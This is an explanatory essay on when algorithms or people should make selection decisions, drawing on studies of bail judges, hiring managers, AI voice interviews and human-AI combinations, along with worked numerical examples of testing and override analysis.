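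A model that predicts missed court dates better than judges do may still lead to worse decisions if judges also have other aims. They might worry more about violence than about missed court dates, or hesitate to jail someone who would lose a job or leave children without a parent. Kleinberg and colleagues call the resulting error "omitted payoff bias", and say they chose to study bail partly because the law limits what judges may consider. They would not draw the same conclusion about sentencing, where judges also weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse.

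The researchers could check whether the judges were accepting more missed court appearances in order to prevent violence. The judges weren't, because ranking defendants by their risk of missing court would have reduced both. That ranking would have cut all rearrests by 11.1%, and rearrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. A model trained on those three crimes would have cut rearrests for them by 57.3%, but would have cut missed appearances by only 3.4%.

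Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on jobs or families. Instead they pointed to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which eight of 16 judges, picked at random, received guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges moved towards the guidelines, which Kleinberg and colleagues took as a sign that the judges' earlier decisions had not been serving some other aim. This is weak evidence, because a judge may follow official guidelines to avoid blame.

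The researchers have a better argument against the idea that judges were using valuable information missing from the database. They built a model that predicted judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. Jailing the people this model expected judges to jail produced roughly half the gain of the risk model, so whatever made real judges depart from their usual pattern seems to have hurt their predictions on average. Psychologists found the same result with statistical copies of experts.

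Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, takes the objection about aims further. In the 2022 working paper, he shows that if a judge's aims may depend in any way on every recorded fact, no pattern of decisions can prove that she misjudged the risk. Suppose she jails people who have never missed court and releases people who miss it constantly. She might value the freedom of the second group more, which would be bizarre, but the data can't rule it out. He also points out that when Kleinberg and colleagues pool all the judges, they have to assume that judges share the same aims, apply them to every kind of defendant and have equally good private information.

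Rambachan tests judges one at a time and allows their aims to differ, but he must specify in advance which facts a judge may care about for their own sake, such as the defendant's race and age. Other facts, such as earlier missed court dates, may affect her decision only by changing her prediction. So among defendants of the same race and age range, she should not jail people from a safer group while releasing people from a riskier one.

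That requires a limit on how many of the jailed defendants would have missed court, which can be worked out from the lenient judges' releases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strict judge sees 100 low-risk defendants of the same race and age group, releases 70 and jails 30. Of the 70, 6 miss court. Lenient judges release 90 out of 100 similar defendants, and 9 of the 90 miss court. At most, the other 10 would all have missed court too, for a total of 19 in 100. Six of the strict judge's 70 released defendants missed court, so at most 13 of the 30 she jailed would have done so, or 43%. If she also released a high-risk group of the same race and age in which 55% missed court, she ranked the two groups wrongly, and neither private information nor an aim that depends only on race and age can explain it.

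Rambachan applied this test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases and found that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes. These judges didn't distinguish enough between people at very low risk and people at very high risk. Because 20% is a minimum, the other judges may have made systematic mistakes too. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, got similar results whether they assumed judges could care about race alone, race and age, or race and whether the charge was a felony.

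A judge could also look mistaken because she cares about something other than what the test measures. If she is reluctant to jail married people, for example, and married people in her court happen to miss more court dates, her mercy would look like a mistake. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge this, and also note that New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, after the period they studied, so today's judges may do better or worse.

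I find the judges' treatment of the most extreme cases hard to defend in light of the two studies, but the studies don't justify giving a model the remaining cases. In the 2022 version of his paper, Rambachan estimated that using a model in place of the judges who made mistakes, but only in the extreme cases, could improve a combined measure of missed appearances and jailing by up to 20% in the worst case. Replacing those judges in every case could make the measure up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight society gives to missed appearances and to jailing. Neither study compares jail with a text-message reminder, the alternative that Wang and colleagues raised.

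### Trying less familiar applicants

A model that learns only from past hires will keep choosing people like them. It gets no outcomes for anyone else, so its mistakes about them go uncorrected. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2025, first circulated in 2020), Li, Raymond and Bergman built a résumé-screening algorithm designed to select some less familiar applicants for interviews. They treat hiring as a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, where a gambler has to divide her coins between the machine that has paid best so far and machines she has hardly tried.

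Their algorithm scores applicants on their upside potential, meaning how good they might plausibly turn out to be. A simple version adds a bonus for uncertainty:

priority = estimated chance of success + standard error of the estimate

Suppose that 30% of 400 past interviewees from a familiar background succeeded, and 25% of 16 from an unfamiliar one. The standard errors are about 2 and 11 percentage points. Adding these to the success rates gives priorities of 32% and 36%, so the unfamiliar applicant gets the interview. If the employer goes on to interview 100 people from the unfamiliar background and the rate is still 25%, the standard error falls to about 4 points and the priority to 29%. The familiar group then has the higher priority, and the employer has a good reason for preferring it.

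Li and colleagues tested their algorithm on nearly 90,000 past applications to a Fortune 500 company that had rejected about 95% of applicants at the résumé stage. According to MIT Sloan, they compared it with the company's own decisions and with two conventional models, one that never changed and one updated after each round of 100 applicants. The exploring algorithm chose higher-quality interviewees than the company had, and in simulations it also learned more effectively when different applicants' potential changed over time.

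However, Li and colleagues measured quality by whether applicants were eventually hired. That shows that the algorithm found people who were offered the job and accepted it, but not that they did it well. If interviewers dislike an unfamiliar group, they will reject the members the algorithm selects, and the algorithm will learn to stop selecting them.

Inconsistency makes recruiters less accurate, but it can also provide some exploration by accident. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that when recruiters are inconsistent enough, they let through some applicants they would usually reject, and a model can learn from those applicants that the usual rejection was a mistake. If recruiters are consistently biased, the model will copy the bias or make it worse.

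### Tests to run before adoption

An organisation should first test the model on held-out cases, meaning past cases that nobody used to build it. The most recent cases are best, since the model will have to work on future applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a version on cases up to 2012, tested it on early 2013 and found gains at least as large. They also set aside 203,338 cases until the final version of their study, because a developer who keeps adjusting a model after seeing test results ends up fitting it to the test.

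The test should compare the model with the current selectors when both choose the same number of people, and also with a simple formula. In New York, logistic regression, a much older method, also beat the judges, but the boosted trees produced gains about 25% larger. A small employer may decide that the extra gain isn't worth using a model nobody can explain. An employer that hires 20 people a round will have so few held-out cases that the test can detect only a very bad model.

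The next step is a silent trial, in which the model scores current applicants but nobody who decides can see the scores. This catches faults that don't show up in old data, such as an input that reaches the database only after the decision, or a vendor's update that shifts every score. Since the scores can't influence the recruiters, the employer also gets a record of where the model disagrees with their independent judgment. Before the trial starts, the employer should choose one version of the model to use throughout and write down what would count as a failure.

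A silent trial still doesn't show how rejected applicants would have done. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, discusses new statistical methods for cases where the evidence comes from the system that the organisation wants to improve. But to get a precise answer, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) has to assume that the recorded facts account for who was selected and that every kind of person had some chance of being selected.

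Limited random selection makes both assumptions true for part of the pool. The invented employer could keep 90 of its 100 interview places for the highest-scoring applicants and fill the other 10 by lottery from the remaining 910, leaving out anyone who lacks a legally required licence. The interviewers shouldn't know who was chosen by lottery. If 1 of the 10 proves good enough to hire, the best estimate is that 10% of eligible applicants below the cutoff are, but the true figure could be from under 1% to about 45%. If five such rounds find 5 good applicants out of 50, the range narrows to between 3% and 22%. To learn how these applicants perform in the job, the employer has to hire some of those chosen by lottery.

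The lottery denies 10 strong applicants an interview in each round, so management should approve its size and publish the rule. Whether a lottery is acceptable depends on how serious the consequences are. A welfare agency can investigate a small random sample of claimants to find out what its fraud model misses, though it should keep the investigations light, since most of those people will have done nothing wrong. A court can't use a lottery to release people accused of murder, but it can compare judges who already differ in leniency. A legislature could also allow random release for minor charges when the judge is undecided.

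## Choosing how people and the algorithm share the cases

Even if a model beats the recruiters in a test, the employer still has to fit it into a process that includes them. It can do this in several ways, which give the recruiters very different amounts of control. The table applies six of them to the invented employer's 1,000 applicants and 100 interview places.

| Arrangement | What people do | Who in fact decides |
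|---|---|---|
| The algorithm screens out, and people choose from the rest | Managers meet the top 100 | The cutoff for 900 applicants, managers for 100 |
| The algorithm orders the files, and people read them all | Recruiters read 1,000 files, highest score first | Recruiters, if they have time to reach the last file |
| The algorithm recommends, and people may override | A recruiter approves or changes each recommendation | Recruiters where they check the file, the algorithm where they don't |
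| People rate, and a formula decides | Recruiters rate each applicant on set scales | Whoever set the weights and cutoff, together with the raters |
| A machine interviews, and people decide | Recruiters review the interviews and choose | Recruiters, using evidence that the machine collected |
| The algorithm settles clear cases, and people settle uncertain ones | Recruiters read 200 files near the cutoff | The algorithm for 800 applicants, recruiters for 200 |

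In the first arrangement, the cutoff alone determines the outcome for the 900 applicants whom managers never see. If managers spend ten minutes on each file, they spend about 17 hours on the other 100.

Screening people out can still be sensible if the formula is good, but a manager can't reconsider someone whose file she never sees. An employer that screens this way should put much of its effort into choosing the weights and the cutoff.

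Some employers have a manager review the cases that the algorithm rejects. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies in which this review improved applicants' reactions to the organisation. Better reactions don't show that the managers corrected mistakes, because a manager who upholds nearly every rejection may still reassure applicants.

### How long it takes to read the files

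A recruiter who spends ten minutes on each of 1,000 files needs 167 hours, which is more than four working weeks. That gives her time to notice, for example, that someone changed jobs often because of fixed-term contracts. At thirty seconds each, she needs about 8 hours, but she only has time to look at the score and the most recent job title.

If the algorithm ranks the files but recruiters have only 40 hours, at ten minutes per file they will read the top 240. The other 760 applicants will miss out because of their scores, just as they would with a cutoff. Nobody chose 240 as the limit, and it will be lower in a week when a recruiter is ill.

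The same problem arises when the algorithm makes recommendations. A recruiter who approves 1,000 in a day can override any of them but has little time to find a reason to. Even if she had more time, the result would depend on how good her overrides were and how much the displayed score had already influenced her.

Suppose the algorithm invites the top 40 applicants, rejects the bottom 760 and sends the 200 uncertain files in between to recruiters, who fill the remaining 60 places. Reading only those 200 files takes 33 hours. Recruiters choose most of the people who get an interview, but 760 applicants are still rejected without a person considering the decision. The two boundaries of the uncertain group are parameters, so the person who approves the cutoff should approve them too.

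### Letting people rate and a formula decide

People can also rate the evidence and let a formula make the final decision, an approach supported by Einhorn's 1972 study of pathologists. At the invented employer, recruiters would rate each applicant's form and experience on written scales. The formula would then combine these ratings with the test result and select the top 100.

This arrangement doesn't save any reading time, because someone still has to rate 1,000 applicants. A rater who knows the weights can also regain control of the decision by inflating the ratings of an applicant she favors. Giving the form a 5 instead of a 3, for example, adds two points to the total when the weights are equal. The employer can make this harder by having different people rate the form and the experience, and by hiding the total until all the ratings are in.

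### Whether combinations beat the better partner

Researchers have mostly tested the arrangement in which an AI system advises and a person decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

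In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The results below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the combination did better.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis, mostly older AI | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
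|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI helped people, but the better of the two working alone would have done better still. An employer may care only about the first row if the law requires a person to decide, but should also look at the second if a formula is allowed to decide.

In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on who was better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both partners, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

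| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. A rough calculation for the hotel reviews shows how hard this is for people who are not good at the task. A review is either fake or genuine, so whenever the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 477 of 1,000 reviews, and the AI will be right in about 69% of those cases. To do better than the AI alone, the person must therefore decide more of those cases correctly than if she always went with the AI's answer.

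Selection decisions are probably more like the hotel reviews than the birds, because formulas usually predict performance at least as well as selectors do. The 2024 analysis also found a loss of 0.27 in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a recruiter does when deciding whether to invite or reject an applicant. If an employer's formula predicts better than its recruiters, letting them override its recommendations will probably work better than the recruiters alone but worse than the formula alone.

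That is only an expectation, because results varied greatly between experiments and many participants were students or paid online workers. A recruiter who knows something important that the formula doesn't may do better. Part of the measured loss may also be an artefact, since picking whichever partner scored higher in an experiment favours the one that got lucky. A further weakness of the 2026 analysis is that AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also left out simple predictive models, so the 2024 results are more relevant to an ordinary scoring formula.

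Neither analysis has much evidence on giving people and AI different parts of a task. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work in a planned way, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work did better, but Vaccaro and colleagues call this result exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

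### Letting a machine conduct the interview

The work of interviewing divides naturally, since one party can ask the questions and another can judge the answers. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the firm randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

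The voice agent combined a large language model with software that recognises and produces speech. It followed the recruiters' interview guide and told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. After the interview, applicants took a language and analytical test. A recruiter then reviewed the recording, transcript and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

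| Share of all applicants assigned to each interviewer | Recruiter | AI voice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Recruiters don't seem to have simply lowered their standards. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60.1% of those interviewed by the AI were still employed after a month, compared with 56.5% of the others. Yet 61% of the firm's recruiters who were surveyed had predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality.

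One reason may be that the AI was more thorough. It covered at least ten of the guide's 14 topics in half its interviews, while recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. Recruiters were also much more likely to end an interview early because the applicant didn't meet a requirement. That saves time, but the recruiter has then decided the case before hearing the rest of the evidence.

The AI may not be the only cause of the improvement, however, because the experiment changed two things at once. Recruiters who conducted an interview also judged it, whereas those who judged the AI's interviews had never spoken to the applicants. An employer could separate the two jobs without AI by having one recruiter interview and another decide.

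Handing the interview to an AI also changed how much weight recruiters gave each score, even though the firm had told them to apply the same criteria whoever asked the questions. After allowing for differences between jobs, recruiters and applicants, Jabarian and Henkel found that an interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 10.0 percentage points when the recruiter had done the interview, but by only 7.1 points when the AI had. For the language test, the effect was 11.5 points when the recruiter had done the interview and 13.7 when the AI had. Recruiters may have been right to rely less on interviews they hadn't conducted, but management should know about the change.

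The process didn't get faster either. Among successful remote applicants, the median time from first interview contact to offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a recruiter. Reviewing an interview with someone you haven't met takes time, and applicants now waited for the decision rather than the interview. The median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 with a recruiter. Technical failures affected 7% of the AI's interviews, and 5% ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI.

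People made every hiring decision in this experiment, but they didn't see every applicant. The firm first gave online applicants an automatic "engagement score" for how much detail they had provided, and screened out those below a threshold before any interview. The firm therefore used the first arrangement in the table as well as the fifth.

A month is a short time to judge a hire. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in a September 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended, but the random assignment and registered plan make the main results fairly credible. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, he thinks the current technology best suits structured jobs with many applicants.

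Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, tested AI interviews for junior technical jobs. Their system also rated each applicant's skills, so it did more of the judging than PSG's did. In the first of two experiments, all 1,108 applicants had completed an AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the resulting report. Shortlisted applicants then had a final interview with a manager who didn't know which group of recruiters had chosen them. Of those chosen by recruiters who saw the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen using only résumés and a résumé score. The true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. The second experiment found a difference of 20 points, but the true difference could be zero. Neither experiment measured performance in the job, and two of the researchers are affiliated with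 the platform that sells the system.

The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and about three-quarters of the people invited never completed it. If the same happened at the invented employer, 750 of the 1,000 applicants would drop out before anyone considered them. The other 250 would spend about 146 hours talking to the machine, nearly as long as a recruiter would need to read every file. Aka and colleagues found that people who completed the interview were more likely to have a new job five months later, which suggests they were more serious about changing jobs. But the researchers also cite a 2026 experiment by Avery and others in which a required AI interview put off the best-qualified applicants and women most.

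Letting applicants choose their interviewer may be unfair to some of them. At PSG, 78% of those given the choice picked the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who picked a recruiter. In later work on the same partnership, described in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, choice helped the firm and highly skilled applicants but put less experienced ones at a disadvantage.

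### When it is worth calling on a person

An employer that automates the clear cases needs a rule for sending the others to a person. The simplest rule is to send those closest to the cutoff, but it misses mistakes far from the cutoff. The applicant with the forged licence had the third-highest score, so under this rule the employer would invite that applicant without anyone opening the file. Assigning someone to read a small random sample of the supposedly clear cases would catch some of these mistakes.

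Fish, Sen and Ziani (2025), in *Centralization vs Decentralization in Hiring and Admissions*, offer a mathematical model of when it pays to look beyond a central score. A university committee admits doctoral students on a score that measures their ability imperfectly. A professor also cares how well each student's interests fit her laboratory, so the value of a student to her is:

value = α × fit + (1 − α) × ability

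Here α is the importance of fit, from 0 to 1. Because the committee ignores fit, the students it sends her are only average on it, and average fit counts as zero. If their ability is 1.5 above average, they are worth 1.2 to her when α is 0.2 but only 0.3 when α is 0.8. The more she cares about fit, the more reason she has to read further applications herself. Reading takes effort, though, so it pays only while:

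chance of admitting the student × expected value if admitted > cost of reading the file

In the model, local choice can also harm people whose records are harder to interpret. Suppose that two groups of students are equally good, but one comes from universities the professor knows. For that group, 80% of the variation in her estimates reflects real differences between students, compared with 40% for the other group. If she admits anyone she expects to be above average, the gain from reading a file, before accounting for her effort, is about 0.40 times the square root of that share, or 0.36 for the familiar group and 0.25 for the unfamiliar one. If the gain must exceed 0.30 to justify the effort, she will read only files from the familiar group and will not admit even the best student from the other.

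These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the warning from Fish and colleagues that decentralised admission can create large disparities between applicants. Their model compares a central committee with individual professors, not an algorithm with people, and it hasn't been tested on real admissions. It still gives an employer a reason to set centrally how much time managers spend reading unfamiliar applicants' files, rather than letting each manager read the files she finds easiest.

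Another way to save reading time is to ask a person about only part of each case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, assume that an AI has rated every factor in a case and that people have time to rate only a few. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking a person about one factor is:

value of asking = relevance² × unexplained variation

Unexplained variation is how much people's ratings differ from case to case in ways that the AI's ratings don't predict. Relevance is how strongly that unexplained part predicts the outcome. In an invented example, an employer considers three factors:

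| Factor | Relevance | Unexplained variation | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of writing | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Relevant experience | 0.4 | 0.8 | **0.128** |
| Layout of the form | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.0025 |

Recruiters should spend their time judging experience. The AI might rate everyone's writing a full point too high, but if it still ranks applicants in the right order, the employer can subtract a point and doesn't need a recruiter to judge the writing. The AI may be very bad at judging layout, but layout hardly matters.

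Tan and colleagues tested the idea on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality and the strength of the evidence, and tried to predict the paper's average score. With the AI's ratings of all ten aspects and human ratings of just three, their predictions were almost as accurate as with human ratings of all ten. The same three aspects were the best ones for people to rate on every paper, so a conference could have asked all its reviewers about only those.

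The test probably makes the method look better than it would be in use. Reviewers had not rated the ten aspects separately, so the researchers used a language model to extract ratings from the written reviews. The target was also the reviewers' own score, which reflects their opinion of a paper, not its quality.

With this approach, a recruiter at the invented employer could spend two minutes on each of the 1,000 applicants, checking only their experience. That would take 33 hours, the same as reading 200 uncertain files in full. The approach would suit an employer whose software often misreads experience. Reading 200 whole files makes more sense if the software's mistakes are varied and cluster near the cutoff.

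### Why a list of strengths is not enough

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, warn policymakers that a system combining people and algorithms is more than the sum of its parts and creates problems of its own. They call dividing the work by what each side does better the "MABA-MABA trap", after the phrase "men are better at, machines are better at". An organisation falls into this trap if it adds a person wherever the machine is weak, reasoning that people understand context and notice unusual cases while machines are fast and consistent.

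A list describes what people can do alone and under good conditions. A recruiter may be excellent at understanding an unusual career, but she won't show it if she has only thirty seconds per file. At PSG, nobody could have predicted from a list that recruiters would give less weight to interviews they hadn't conducted, or that their decisions would take longer.

An organisation can still divide the work according to strengths. In Einhorn's method, people make the ratings and a formula combines them, but he measured how well the two worked together. A list of strengths can suggest an arrangement to try, and the employer then has to test the whole arrangement with the number of recruiters and the hours they will have in practice.

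Crootof and colleagues also advise policymakers to be clear about what the person is there to do. They list many possible roles, including correcting errors, protecting people's dignity and slowing a process down. A person who corrects errors needs time, information that the algorithm lacks and the authority to change the result. If the role is to let rejected applicants talk to a human being, the person needs to meet them, and may be worth having even if decisions become no more accurate. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled measured performance on a task, so they can't show whether those conversations are worthwhile.

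## When reviewers overrule the algorithm

When an algorithm recommends and a person decides, the person changes the result only by departing from a recommendation. A recruiter might invite someone the algorithm ranked 140th, or a judge might jail a defendant the algorithm recommended releasing. Employers and courts allow such overrides because the reviewer may know something that the algorithm doesn't. But she may also be wrong, and it is hard to tell from a single file whether she is right, because a mistaken override usually comes with a sensible reason too. Researchers therefore look at many overrides and check how they turned out.

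In the best studies of hiring and bail, overrides made results worse on average, though a few reviewers did better than the algorithm. Two studies of a child-abuse hotline are more encouraging. A study of sentencing raises a different problem, since reviewers can override the algorithm to serve an aim it was not designed for.

### Managers who hired against the test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to a simple service job. The researchers can't name the job, but it resembles data entry or call-centre work. The test covers computer skills, personality and how the applicant would handle various situations. From the answers, an algorithm rates each applicant green for high potential, yellow for moderate or red for low. The firms encouraged their human-resources managers to use the ratings but let them hire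 whomever they preferred.

The test itself seems to have helped. Firms introduced it at different sites at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare sites before and after. With the test, new workers stayed just over 25% longer. This matters because firms spend the first weeks on paid training, and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days.

The researchers then looked at 445 managers and counted their exceptions. A manager makes one exception for each pair in which she hires an applicant and passes over another with a better colour. Suppose she has four green and three yellow applicants for three jobs, and hires two greens and one yellow. The yellow applicant has gone ahead of two greens, so she has made two exceptions. If she had hired all three yellows, she would have made 3 × 4 = 12, the most possible. Her exception rate is:

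exceptions made / most exceptions possible = 2 / 12, or about 17%

The average exception rate was 22%. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful. Among managers at the same site with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6% shorter. The test also helped less at sites that made more exceptions, lengthening stays by about 26% at a site with an average exception rate but by only about 9% at a site one standard deviation above that.

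Some of this could have innocent explanations. The data don't record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned her down would look as if she had ignored the test. But the result held when Hoffman and colleagues kept only the pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this should happen less often. Some managers may also have happened to get weak green applicants, so the researchers looked at people whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed roughly 12% longer than those reds. Passed-over greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is too noisy to be strong evidence.

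Managers might also have made exceptions to hire people who would work faster, even if they left sooner. The researchers had output per hour for about a quarter of hires and found no sign that exceptions raised it.

The study wasn't an experiment, and a manager's insight may count for little in the job it covered. People worked alone on one repetitive task, and the managers who hired them generally didn't supervise them afterwards. In *The Hiring Revolution*, a 2026 Analysis Group interview, Hoffman says the pattern varied across managers. The study gives an employer filling senior posts a reason to check its own overrides, but not an estimate of how much harm they do.

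### Judges who did better than the algorithm

Bail gives a cleaner test, because judges are legally supposed to consider only whether a defendant will miss court or get arrested again. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. These figures come from their 2023 working paper, which covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. The algorithm recommended jail for about 16% of defendants. Judges overruled it in 54% of those cases and in 12% of the cases where it recommended release, or 18% of all cases.

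A judge may override the algorithm simply because she wants to release more people than it does, which says nothing about how well she predicts. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate when it releases the same share

The misconduct rate here is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of the 80 commit misconduct, a rate of 17.5%. If the algorithm had released the 80 defendants with the lowest scores, 12 would have committed misconduct, a rate of 15%. The judge's overrides therefore add 2.5 percentage points to the misconduct rate. A judge who released the 90 defendants with the lowest scores would add nothing, no matter how often she departed from the algorithm's recommendations.

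The 80 defendants the algorithm would release include some whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released (the problem of selective labels). But as in New York, defendants are assigned to judges more or less at random, and some judges release nearly everyone below a given score. Angelova and colleagues used those judges' cases to estimate how everyone with such scores would behave if released.

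Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 points on average. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had picked the same number of people to release by lottery. The second figure is quite uncertain, since the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of them. The researchers estimate that if the city had released everybody, 14.7% would have gone on to misconduct, compared with 15.9% of the people whom judges chose to release. (There would still have been more misconduct in total, about 147 cases per 1,000 defendants instead of 132, because more people would have been out.)

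The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. The difference doesn't look like luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues split the 62 into two groups, those with at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm and everyone else. I'll call these the weaker and stronger groups, though the stronger group includes some judges whose results were unclear.

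The two groups overrode the algorithm equally often and for people with similar scores. Experience, sex, race, party and a law degree made no clear difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

The groups seem to have differed in how they used private information, which is anything the reviewer knows and the algorithm doesn't use. The researchers built a statistical copy of each group from the facts the algorithm used. The two copies performed almost equally well, but the stronger judges did better than their copy and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. In terms of the lens model, the stronger judges had some of the unmodelled knowledge that most people in Karelaia and Hogarth's studies lacked.

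Much of this private information was in a written report, which also listed the algorithm's inputs. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which was held by video and lasted less than five minutes. The weaker judges were much less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither predicts risk well. They were also more likely to release people with a warning from a pretrial officer, though these warnings do predict risk. They relied more on money bail, without any record of what the defendant could afford. The stronger judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drugs and alcohol. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the weaker ones gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the stronger ones to mental health, substance abuse and money.

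The weaker judges also reacted to other judges' cases. When a defendant out on bail was arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime, the next judge to see that case had usually played no part in the release. Yet the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after they saw such a case. The stronger judges' release rate barely changed.

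Other aims don't seem to explain why the weaker judges did worse. The result was similar for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests taken separately. In every group of defendants the researchers examined, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The judges who predicted better also tended to have smaller racial gaps between defendants who posed the same risk, so it seems unlikely that the weaker judges were giving up accuracy for fairness.

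Letting only the best 10% of judges override the algorithm would be difficult, because even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to show reliably how good an individual judge was. An employer whose recruiters each make a dozen overrides a year could not quickly tell which recruiters override well.

### When overrides change a racial gap

Kentucky's bail tool adds up points from 12 questions. A defendant gets 7 points for having another case pending, and 2 each for having no verified local address, an earlier misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug use. Someone with all four gets 13 points, which counts as moderate risk. One earlier felony conviction would raise the total to 14, which counts as high. Judges saw the risk level but not the points.

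In June 2011 the legislature began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, about 90% of cases. Judges had done this in only 32% of those cases. They could still set money bail by saying a few words to the court official by phone.

The tool's predictions stayed the same, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could isolate the effect of the recommendation. After allowing for judges who had previously ignored the risk levels, she found that among people just below the high-risk line, the recommendation raised the share released without money bail by 30–40%. She attributes this to the protection from blame it gave judges. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) points out that the public notices when a judge releases someone who goes on to offend, but nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have come back to court. After the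 law changed, a judge could share the blame for a release with the legislature.

The judges didn't follow the recommendation equally for everyone. Albright's slides on the study compare what happened with what would have happened if the recommendations had been automatic:

| Released without money bail | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| If recommendations were automatic | 94.8% | 91.5% | 3.3 points |
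| What judges did | 46.0% | 36.7% | 9.3 points |

Following the tool's recommendations would have produced a racial gap in release without money bail, but the judges' decisions nearly tripled it. Judges were less likely to release Black defendants without money bail than white defendants with identical scores. Some of this came from differences between judges. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher responded to the recommendation 3.8 points less. The local crime rate and the judge's race, experience and contested elections didn't seem to explain this. Albright suggests that a recommendation may protect judges less from blame in some counties than in others. A legislature that checks only the tool for racial bias will miss most of the gap.

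A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) on Kentucky and Virginia found that the reforms had little or no effect on how many people were in jail or prison. That doesn't contradict Albright's result, since some defendants can pay money bail and go home anyway. The brief also found that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations.

### When the reviewer has a different aim

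Virginia judges received a risk score when sentencing people for felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores changed sentences but produced no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. According to the 2019 version of the study, people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, though judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

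One reason was how judges treated young defendants. The 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reports that judges systematically showed them leniency despite their high risk of reoffending. If the only goal is to prevent crime, this is a large and predictable mistake. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, and a judge may know that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he is less to blame than a 40-year-old.

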